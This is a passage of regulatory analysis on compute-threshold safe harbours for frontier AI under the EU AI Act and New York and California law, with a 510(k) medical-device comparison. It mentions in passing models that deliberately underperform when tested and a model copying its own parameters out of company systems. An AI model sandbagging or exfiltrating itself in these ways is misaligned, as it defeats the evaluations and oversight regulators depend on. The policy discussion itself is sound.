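On Epoch AI's figures, with Grok-3 as the largest model, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate are above it. The number of models above this relative threshold would also grow much more slowly than the number above a fixed one. Epoch AI forecasts that about 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run will appear in 2030, while 235 models will have crossed 10^26 FLOP by then. Eleven is within the chairs' range of 5 to 15, although they counted companies, and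 close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues would single out. In Epoch AI's other two scenarios the number is 3 and 56, so a relative threshold does not guarantee a small group.

Moving the compute threshold does not correct for differences in efficiency. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, is one of the six models above it, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model from 2025, is below it at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

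A relative line also makes planning harder. If a rival finishes a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the line moves from 4.6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and a developer with a model of 10^26 finds that the safety work it has just paid for was unnecessary. The regulator could fix this by announcing each year's line in advance, based on the previous year's largest run, but it would have to know how large that run was. If it had to infer the figure from benchmark scores, an average error of a factor of 2.2 would put a line of 4.6 × 10^25 anywhere from 2.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. A regulator that receives notifications from developers has better information than an outsider, but only about the models they report.

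A deeper objection to a threshold that rises with the largest models is that a model's danger may not depend on how it compares with others. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone attack a hospital this year, it can still do so after a rival has trained a model 20 times as large. Exempting it makes sense only if defences have improved, if everybody already has access to equally capable models, or if earlier reviews have shown that models of that kind are safe. A rule-maker can keep some protection by combining the rising threshold with tests for specific dangerous abilities that have fixed limits. The EU and the American states handle the legal power to change the threshold differently.

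### The case for tolerating false alarms

Heim and Koessler see reasons to accept many false alarms, at least near the frontier. When they wrote, companies had reported that their most advanced models lacked dangerous abilities, but these models already showed some warning signs, and a government may reasonably want to verify such a claim. There was also some uncertainty about the full abilities of models below the frontier. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold below the frontier might be justified later, if society adapts to new abilities more slowly than companies develop them.

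A model that is low-risk at release may not stay that way. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training, because later techniques could bring out abilities that today's tests do not find. At the low end of their five- to twentyfold estimate, Model B would perform like a model of 10^26 FLOP. An evaluation that finds nothing in 2026 would then have been an early check on a model that became a concern in 2027. This argument is much stronger for a model whose parameters anyone can download, since its developer cannot withdraw it later.

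A review that finds no problems is still useful. The developer can use the reviewed model as the safe reference for later ones, so one false alarm can prevent several others. The regulator also learns how harmless models score, which it needs to know to estimate the false-alarm rate or move the cut-off with confidence. If reviewers closely examine only suspicious models, the regulator has nothing to compare them with.

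This assumes that reviewers have time to do the work properly. Reviewers who find nothing in ten reports out of eleven may read the eleventh less carefully, and a long queue will encourage them to approve reports quickly. A regulator that can hire more staff as the number of models grows can therefore more easily tolerate false alarms. A regulator with a fixed budget has to raise the threshold, improve its screening or accept that it will read some reports only superficially.

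## Dangerous models that qualify

A dangerous model can qualify for a safe harbour without anybody cheating. Its developer may count the FLOP correctly and run every required test, but the model may still have an ability that neither the count nor the tests reveal. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the loss from one such miss was greater than the safe harbour's total savings.

Whether a screen catches such a model depends on why the model is more dangerous than it looks.

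| Why the model is more dangerous than it looks | Compute line | Benchmark line | Comparison with a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned from a stronger model's outputs | Misses it, unless the stronger model's compute counts too | Catches it if the tests cover the dangerous ability | Catches it if it now beats the reference |
| It gained new training or tools after the count | Catches further training if the count is cumulative, misses tools | Catches it only if somebody tests again | Catches it only if somebody compares again |
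| Users let it compute for much longer | Misses it | Catches it if testers allow as much computing | Catches it if both models get as much computing as an attacker would use |
| It is a specialist trained on hazardous data | Misses it, unless there is a lower line for such data | Catches it only with tests for that hazard | Should catch it as a new way to cause harm, if the rule covers specialists at all |
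| Somebody else changed it after release | Usually misses it, because the change needs little compute | Catches it only if the modifier runs the tests | Catches it only if the modifier makes the comparison |
| Testers did not bring out all it can do | Unaffected | Misses it | Misses it, unless the reference's score is too low by as much |

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model along with six smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. DeepSeek reported that the smaller model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1. A mathematics benchmark would show how close the two are, but the amount of compute used for the fine-tuning would not.

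How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) cite Orca, a model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. They also cite an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They estimate a saving of up to tenfold, which is probably too high because some of their evidence concerns the student's size rather than its training compute, and a smaller student does not always match its teacher. With a 2.5-fold saving, Model A (5 × 10^24 FLOP) could perform like a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. With a tenfold saving, it could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

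The EU's way of counting closes part of this gap. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), a developer that trains on private synthetic data must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for data it discarded. Suppose the teacher is Model C, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. By a rule of thumb in Pistillo and Villalobos's paper, running a model of that size takes about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Generating a trillion tokens would add 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to the student's count, leaving 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP for other training before it reached the 10^25 threshold. If the developer generated ten trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the data alone would take the student over the threshold.

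Synthetic data that anyone can access does not count, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer might therefore keep its synthetic data from counting by publishing it before training on it.

These figures exclude the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Model C, the teacher. The guidelines' general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and a strict reading could include the teacher's training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, in the separate test for whether a model is general-purpose, the original model's compute counts toward a distilled model's total. If the Commission applied the same reasoning to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, every model distilled from Model C would exceed it from the start.

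### Gains after the count

A correct FLOP count goes out of date when the developer improves the model. A cumulative count such as the EU's includes post-training, which greatly improved GPT-5. But no count of training compute changes when a developer gives a model a web browser, a place to run code or a second model to check its work.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a model has clear bounds at release and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Neither assumption holds well for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. The business did substantially better in Anthropic's offices after it was given a better model and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system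 then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but a tester who had seen the system only in Anthropic's offices would have badly misjudged how it would perform at the Journal.

A safe harbour threshold applies to one model at a time, so two models that each qualify could be dangerous together. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as powered by two OpenAI models, though nothing suggests that either was exempt.

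### Heavy computation at the time of use

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on each request can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. Model A would then perform like a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the American and European thresholds. For most abilities the gains stop at about that point, but in mathematics and programming they continue much further.

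One way to use the extra computing is to let the model try many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This works only when somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, which is probably why the gains last longest in mathematics and programming. A hacker can tell by checking whether the attack works.

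Pistillo and Villalobos think cost may limit the problem, because a company serving millions of people can't afford to use 1,000 times the computing on every request. Cost is less of a limit for a criminal group that needs only one successful attack and can pay for it.

Benchmarks catch this only if the testers are as persistent as the attacker. Giving the model in the example one try per task would produce a score of 2%. In the simulated network attacks described earlier, models were still improving when the budget reached 100 million tokens, so even that test probably understated what they could do. Some models may also deliberately do worse when tested, and a screen based on scores would not detect this.

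### Specialised models

A model trained on hazardous data can be dangerous in one field and useless in all others. American state law excludes such models. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires a frontier model to be a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data, a general purpose and a wide range of possible tasks. A model that only designs proteins would fall outside the Act even if it were trained with 10^27 FLOP.

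In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. This shows that a specialised model can design a working virus with compute far below the general thresholds, though it is not an example of a dangerous model escaping the rules. The viruses do not infect people, and Evo's developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the main training data. Epoch AI had found no biology model above 10^25 FLOP. General benchmarks would not have flagged Evo either, because it works with DNA sequences and can't answer questions about history or mathematics. A screen needs a direct question about the training data, like the one in METR's template.

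### Models that other people change

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, any screening result applies only to the published version. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Some fine-tuning costs less than 0.01% of what the pre-training cost.

Most of these modifications adapt what a model can already do without adding much. But Pistillo and Villalobos mention one technique that drastically improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The EU's one-third threshold is far higher, so such a change would not trigger it.

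Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. This makes the model more dangerous but leaves its capability scores about the same, so neither a compute threshold nor a capability benchmark would detect the change. The problem is best addressed before publication. According to *Recital 112* of the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, compliance measures may be harder to apply once a developer has released an open model.

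### Proposals to repair the compute line

Pistillo and Villalobos were writing about the AI Act and President Biden's executive order, which was still in force. They describe ways in which developers could avoid a compute threshold and do not document anyone doing so. Their remedies keep compute as the measure but change how it is counted:

- **Fine-tuning** counts towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.
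- **Reused models**, including distilled ones, are covered whenever the teacher is above the threshold. Alternatively, they face a threshold ten times lower, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU.
- **Expanded models**, which a developer makes by adding untrained parameters to a trained model and training the larger result, face a threshold of about half the normal one or less, because expansion saves between 20% and 76% of the compute.
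- **Extra computing at the time of use** counts as the amount of training compute it replaces.

The 15% figure comes from research in which a model's prediction error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, so 14.4% more compute reduces the error by 2%. Pistillo and Villalobos consider that about the smallest improvement that is statistically reliable. They want to exclude lighter fine-tuning so that regulators don't have to track every small adaptation. The proposal is less needed now because the EU and the American states already count fine-tuning by the original developer. It also wouldn't catch the technique that needs less than 1% more compute.

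The simplest of these remedies is to cover the student whenever its teacher is covered. This would also work when a developer trains a large teacher, never releases it and sells only the student, but only if the regulator checks unreleased models. New York's definition helps a little because it makes a company a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, though the student still isn't a frontier model itself.

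A lower threshold for reused models would bring in more companies. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with one above 10^24. The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as reuse. If most developers train on some text written by another model, and any such text counts as reuse, the lower threshold will apply to most developers. If the rule sets a minimum share of model-written text, developers and regulators will argue about the share.

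The last remedy is the hardest to apply because it depends on what happens after release. A developer that runs its own service could count the most computing it allows per request, but the developer of an open model has no such maximum. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that most of the estimates behind their adjustments come from experiments designed for other purposes, so a rule-maker who wrote "ten times lower" into law would be making a rough guess binding.

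### Staying just under a line

Developers who would otherwise be slightly over a threshold have the strongest incentive to stay under it. A company can forecast its compute before training, so it can choose to stay below the threshold.

A developer may lose little capability by stopping training just below the threshold. By the relationship behind the 15% figure, a developer who cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^24 increases the model's prediction error by about 3%. Model B's developer would have to halve its run, which would increase the error by about 11%. The first developer avoids the full duties with a model that is almost as capable as the one it planned, and so almost as dangerous if capability is the source of the danger.

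Economists call this bunching when it produces a visible cluster on the side of a threshold with lighter rules. They have found it in France, where stricter labour rules apply to companies with 50 employees and an unusual number of companies have 49. There is no good evidence yet that AI developers do the same, and public data would be unlikely to reveal it. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. A smaller training run, such as GPT-5's, doesn't prove that a developer was avoiding a threshold either.

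The AI Office is better placed to look for bunching. It can request the technical file that Model A's developer has to keep, which must state the compute used. If files from several companies showed models at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and almost none at 1.1 × 10^25, that would be strong evidence. This check would miss open models, whose developers are exempt from writing the file.

A rule-maker can weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold by increasing duties in steps, so that crossing any one threshold adds less of a burden. It can also keep the power to include a model that falls just below one, as the EU has done.

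### Designation under the AI Act

The EU's main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. A Commission official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025 said DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities "can also be reached with less compute", and named designation as one possible response. According to the guidelines, the Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

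The Act sets out what the Commission must take into account, in a list reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results and other evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
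- its reach in the EU market, including the presumption based on 10,000 business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The list covers most of the ways a general-purpose model can escape a compute threshold. A distilled model could be designated for its benchmark results, and an agent for its tools. Specialised biological models can't be designated, because the power applies only to general-purpose models. The list also doesn't weight its criteria, and it gives a minimum only for reach. A developer can compare its model's FLOP count with 10^25, but it can't work out from the list whether the model will be designated.

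Designation restores full case-by-case review for the model, first by the Commission and then by the developer, who takes on the full duties. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and no sooner than six months after the decision. The threshold still works as before for other developers, provided designations are rare. If they became common, Model A's developer would have to prepare for the full duties anyway.

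The earlier example suggests that even a modest tip-off justifies a review. The screen excused 785 models, one of them dangerous, and a review was worth its cost if the model had at least a one in 800 chance of being dangerous. Reviewing a random excused model would therefore only just break even, but reviewing one five times as likely as average to be dangerous would be worth about five times its cost.

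Getting the tip-off is harder, because Model A's developer doesn't have to submit safety tests to anyone. The Commission can request information from developers below the threshold, and companies that build on a model can lodge a reasoned complaint against its developer. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies to its August requests, some of which had gone to Chinese companies. The requests do not mean that the Commission has found wrongdoing.

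People disagree about where to spend this effort. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies building the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. That makes sense if most of the danger comes from those companies' models, but it would leave the AI Office with little time for models below the threshold.

### New York's distillation clause

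New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also included any model distilled from such a model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could have covered distilled models trained with a fourteenth of the compute that the main threshold required.

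It would have brought back very little individual review. Whether the teacher is a frontier model and what the student cost are both questions of fact. Only the definition of distillation called for judgement. It required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a developer with a slightly weaker student could have disputed.

The clause had a larger gap, because the Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The clause therefore covered a frontier company's own cheaper models, but a start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have had no duties, even though people worry most about outsiders copying frontier models cheaply.

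According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the clause along with the cost threshold. The Act now counts compute as California does, so a model that starts at 9 × 10^25 FLOP can exceed the compute threshold in post-training. A student model trained from scratch on Model C's answers would apparently be judged on its own compute alone. The state office that administers the Act can consider extra reporting requirements, but the statute defines a frontier model, so restoring the clause would probably take another amendment.

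### Incidents that end the exemption

A safe harbour rule could also suspend a model's exemption after a serious incident until somebody has reviewed the model. This would restore case-by-case review for that model without adding work for the others, but only after the harm had begun.

Neither the AI Act nor New York's law automatically ends a model's exemption after an incident. The Commission's guidelines interpret "serious incident" broadly enough to include cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems, but only developers of models with systemic risk have to report one. In New York, both developers and members of the public can report incidents, but only those involving frontier models, so a report about a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not qualify. In the EU, an incident involving Model A could still prompt the Commission to designate it,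 if the Commission heard about it. The Code of Practice comes closest to an automatic rule, since models can lose their exemption if the reference model they were compared with loses its safe status.

If an incident rule ends the exemption when the developer files a report, the developer has a reason not to file one. A better rule would end the exemption when the incident happens and leave developers worse off for hiding an incident than for reporting it. Popular models will also have more incidents simply because more people use them, so reviewers should quickly restore the exemption where the model wasn't at fault.

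### Losing the safe harbour for false statements

The amended RAISE Act bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Violating the ban can lead to a fine but does not remove an exemption. The ban applies only to developers already above 10^26 FLOP. A company that falsely claimed to be below that threshold would have owed the duties all along, so the lie would hide the breach but give the company no legal protection.

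Losing the safe harbour matters more when the exemption depends on the developer's own tests. Suppose a developer claims under the EU code that Medium is similarly safe to Large, but leaves out the benchmarks on which Medium scored higher than Large. If the AI Office found out, the developer would have to get the outside evaluation it had skipped, and might be fined.

Whether fines deter developers from lying depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. In the earlier example, failing to qualify cost a developer €9 million, mostly through delay. If the developer has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed €90 million to make lying unprofitable. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it reaches €90 million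 only for companies with a turnover of at least €3 billion.

Checking for false statements takes less work than reviewing the model, because an investigator can compare the developer's claim with its test records. But that check won't find a dangerous model whose developer honestly reported a weak test. New York's ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A rule that took away the safe harbour for false statements would need a similar exception, or developers would be afraid to rely on the safe harbour.

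## Reviewing the threshold once it is in force

Full evaluations of the models that fail to qualify for the safe harbour show a rule-maker how many of them were harmless. Counting the harmful models that the safe harbour excused requires evaluating some of the excused models too.

### What to record

For each model that fails to qualify for the safe harbour, the regulator should record the figure on which it failed, the full evaluation's findings and cost, and how long the evaluation delayed release. For each model that qualifies, the regulator should record the figure on which it qualified, the version and tools the developer tested, the test date, any reference model, and any later incidents.

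The regulator also needs a list of the excused models, and often there isn't one. California has no such list because its law imposes no requirements on developers whose models were all trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The EU has better records of models excused under the Code of Practice, since each still has a Model Report.

Incident records help, but they mostly cover models already under the full duties, and nobody routinely asks the developer of Model A about incidents. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

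### Checking excused models at random

The regulator picks some excused models at random and evaluates them as fully as models that don't qualify for the safe harbour. Developers should not know in advance which models it will pick, and the regulator shouldn't replace a model because it is awkward to test.

Suppose that a share v of the excused models is dangerous. A random check comes back clean with probability 1 − v, so n checks all come back clean with probability (1 − v)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of v at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

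(1 − v)^n = 0.05, so v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. With 30 clean checks, the bound is about 10%.

| Random checks, all clean | Highest share of dangerous models not ruled out | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Checking 30 excused models would find at least one dangerous model 96% of the time if 10% of excused models were dangerous, but only 45% of the time if 2% were. Finding exactly one among the 30 would give an estimated rate of 3.3%, with an upper bound of about 15%.

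This share is not the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous models that qualify. To convert one into the other, let E be the number of excused models and D the number of dangerous models that the full evaluations found among those that failed to qualify. Then

b = vE / (vE + D).

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the screen excused 785, and the full evaluations found 19 dangerous models among the other 215. If 30 checks of excused models found none dangerous, that result would still be consistent with up to about 75 dangerous models among the 785, and so with a miss rate of up to 75/(75 + 19), or about 80%. The 30 checks would cost €30 million at that example's prices.

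A review pays for itself if at least one in 800 excused models is dangerous. Reviewers would need about 2,400 clean checks to show that the share is lower than that, three times the number of excused models. If only one of the 785 excused models were dangerous, reviewers would have to check 746 of them to be 95% sure of finding it.

The 3/n formula gives a bound that is a little too high when the regulator checks a large part of a small group. If 40 models are excused and 12 random checks find no dangerous ones, the formula gives 25%. But only 28 models remain unchecked, and an exact calculation that accounts for this gives an upper bound of seven dangerous models among the original 40, or 17.5%.

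### Getting more from each check

A regulator can check models near the threshold more often, since dangerous models are most likely to have been missed there, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose 85 of the 785 excused models are close to the threshold and 700 are far from it. The regulator checks 20 of the close ones and 10 of the others, and finds one dangerous model, among the close ones. If it treated the 30 checks as one sample, it would estimate about 26 dangerous models in all. The weighted estimate is 85 × 1/20, or about four. However, finding no dangerous models in ten checks of the 700 distant ones only rules out that more than 26% of them are dangerous, so a dangerous model that scores very low on the screen would probably go unnoticed.

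Recording how close each model came to the danger level also helps. Thirty models that failed every step of a simulated attack are more reassuring than 30 that each stopped one step short of completing it, although both groups count as 30 clean checks.

The evaluation can also miss dangerous models. If it detects only 80% of them, the bound from 30 clean checks rises from 9.5% to about 12%. Weak elicitation makes the checks even less reliable, because they then tend to miss the same models that the screen missed.

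### Who can do the checks

Thirty checks cost about 4% of the €735 million that the safe harbour saves in the example. If 40 models were excused, 12 checks would cancel out 30% of the reviews saved. Staff may be scarcer than money. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. If a check took four people a month, 30 checks would take ten staff-years, more than a quarter of the unit's time in a year.

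The AI Office's powers were not designed for random checks either. According to Mondaq, the Office can run its own evaluation when a developer supplies insufficient information. But if the developer of a model below 10^25 FLOP supplies enough information, the Office has no obvious reason to test the model. The Office can more easily evaluate models excused under the code, because they are still models with systemic risk.

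In November 2026, three civil society groups, along with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, asked EU leaders to fund more of this work. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

### The Commission's power to move the line

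The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP figure without a new law. Under Article 51, it "shall" amend the threshold through a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts under powers the legislators gave it. The Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the measure within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators, so it doesn't have to rely on compute alone.

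The Act requires a yearly review of the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) mentions that review and the Commission's power to change the compute threshold, but gives no schedule for changing the threshold. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, included in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, with regulators and expert groups monitoring it in between.

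By late 2026 the Commission had not used its power to change the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states in September. In February 2026, an internal list of priorities included a review of the compute threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. In September, the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave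 the threshold as 10^25.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that in the same list the Commission also de-prioritised the rules on criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Designation would be the main way to bring a dangerous model back under the requirements after a higher threshold had exempted it, so raising the threshold without settling how designation works would leave more dangerous models exempt.

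### California's yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it cannot change them itself. These definitions contain the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the $500 million revenue test. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the purpose is to keep the definitions in line with technology, scientific literature and accepted standards.

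The recommendations go to the Legislature. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no end date for the reviews. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the department offers guidance that lawmakers could use to redefine who the law covers. Changing the threshold therefore takes another bill. The department has to work mainly from evidence about companies already covered, unless it looks for evidence about the others itself.

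Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which a legislature that acts too early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. They present SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence first, but that only works if officials use it. If California alone changed its threshold, three states would also lose the convenience of sharing one FLOP count.

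### Expiry dates

The EU and Californian thresholds stay in force until someone changes them. A rule-maker who expects revisions to be delayed can set an expiry date instead, but must also say what happens after that date.

If the full duties return automatically, the regulator has a strong reason to finish its review on time, because a delay would subject hundreds of harmless models to those duties. If the duties lapse altogether, companies that dislike them have a reason to obstruct the review. A milder version keeps the threshold but makes each exemption expire after a year or so, after which the developer has to show again that its model qualifies. This is easy when the exemption is based on a FLOP count. When it is based on tests, the developer has to run them again with current tools, which is the main purpose of the expiry date.

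### When a reference model loses its status

Under the Code of Practice, when a safe reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to replace it or to complete the work skipped for the excused models.

An excused model can stay on the market with its exemption during those six months. The code does not require the developer to start with the most dangerous gap, and the developer itself considered the reference model safe, so the AI Office may hear of the problem late. Chains of reference models could extend the time further. Suppose Large was the reference for Medium, and Medium later became the reference for Small. Medium's developer has six months to deal with the loss of Large. If Medium loses its own status only at the end of that period, Small's developer could have another six months.

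A separate duty may prompt a review sooner. Under the European Commission code, a company must bring forward the yearly review of its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer works. Serious incidents and near misses, including ones involving "similar models", can provide those grounds. The code defines "similar models" to include both reference models and the models excused by comparison with them. An accident with Large should therefore raise questions about Medium before anyone formally withdraws Large's status.

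### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The United States has used a similar comparison for medical devices since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell a device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. Over 95% of new devices reach the market this way, according to Yale Daily News (2023). The riskiest devices are supposed to go through premarket approval, which the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* compares to the review of new medicines. Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 serve as predicates, much as the code accepts models released before July 2025.

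Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had recalled 4,007 of them (11.4%) in one of the two more serious recall classes. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled themselves (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), but only 0.8% of devices had such predicates.

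Class I recalls, the most serious kind, are for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) started from 156 devices with a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices cleared on the basis of such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices whose predicates had none. The interval is wide (3.6 to 11.4) but well above 1. Some of the effect may come from the type of device, since a complicated pump is more likely than a bandage to have both a recalled predicate and a recall of its own. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

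The law allows this. Harlan Krumholz, one of Kadakia's co-authors, told Yale Daily News that a device can't be a predicate if the FDA removed it from the market, but still can if its manufacturer withdrew it. The Code of Practice is stricter as written, because a model cannot be a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, regardless of who withdrew it.

### Whether the lighter route let more danger through

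Devices cleared through the 510(k) route had fewer serious recalls than their numbers would suggest. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, reports that they accounted for 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71%). More than 90% of the applications that the FDA reviewed in 2003–2007 used that route.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* makes the same point with later data. Nine years after authorisation, manufacturers had recalled 12.6% of 510(k) devices and 32.0% of those with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.9% and 5.8%. The FDA uses premarket approval for devices whose failure can kill, so the lower recall rates don't show that the lighter 510(k) route is safer. Measuring that route's errors would require putting the same devices through both routes, which nobody has done.

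The evidence is clearer that some devices went through the wrong route. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 228 devices in its highest-risk class through 510(k), and 13 of the 80 recalled devices in the systematic review were in that class.

Error rates also vary within the route, so a single average for a whole safe harbour can hide a category where it works badly. In a 2026 study, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, 6.2% of plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023 were later recalled, compared with 11.4% of all others. Among plastic surgery devices, the rate ranged from 4.1% for lasers and energy devices to 14.6% for implants and fixation, although the second figure is based on only 41 devices.

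### Chains of predicates

A device can be cleared as equivalent to an older device, its predicate, which was itself cleared as equivalent to a still older one. Critics call the result "predicate creep". *Left to Their Own Devices* traces the predicates of a test, cleared in 2008, that identifies where a tumour started. Its predicate was software from 2005 that helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders, whose own predicate was a 1995 kit for detecting illegal drugs. In all three, a computer compares a sample with a database.

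Faults can pass from one device to the next in such a chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* reports that all surgical meshes on the US market came through 510(k), and that the vast majority relied on predicates whose safety and effectiveness had never been adequately assessed. Some patients suffered irreversible complications, though poor surgery was partly responsible. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* notes that equivalence shows at most that a device adds no new hazard, so the device may still have the same hazards as its predicate.

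### The FDA's replies

The FDA has defended the 510(k) route while conceding particular weaknesses. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that 510(k) could not assure safety and should be replaced. The FDA replied that it should not be eliminated. In 2018 the agency announced a plan to push manufacturers towards newer predicates, because nearly a fifth of cleared devices relied on ones more than ten years old. It added that an old predicate did not make a device unsafe. Everhart and colleagues found that devices were slightly less likely to be recalled the older their newest predicate was, which is consistent with the FDA's caution.

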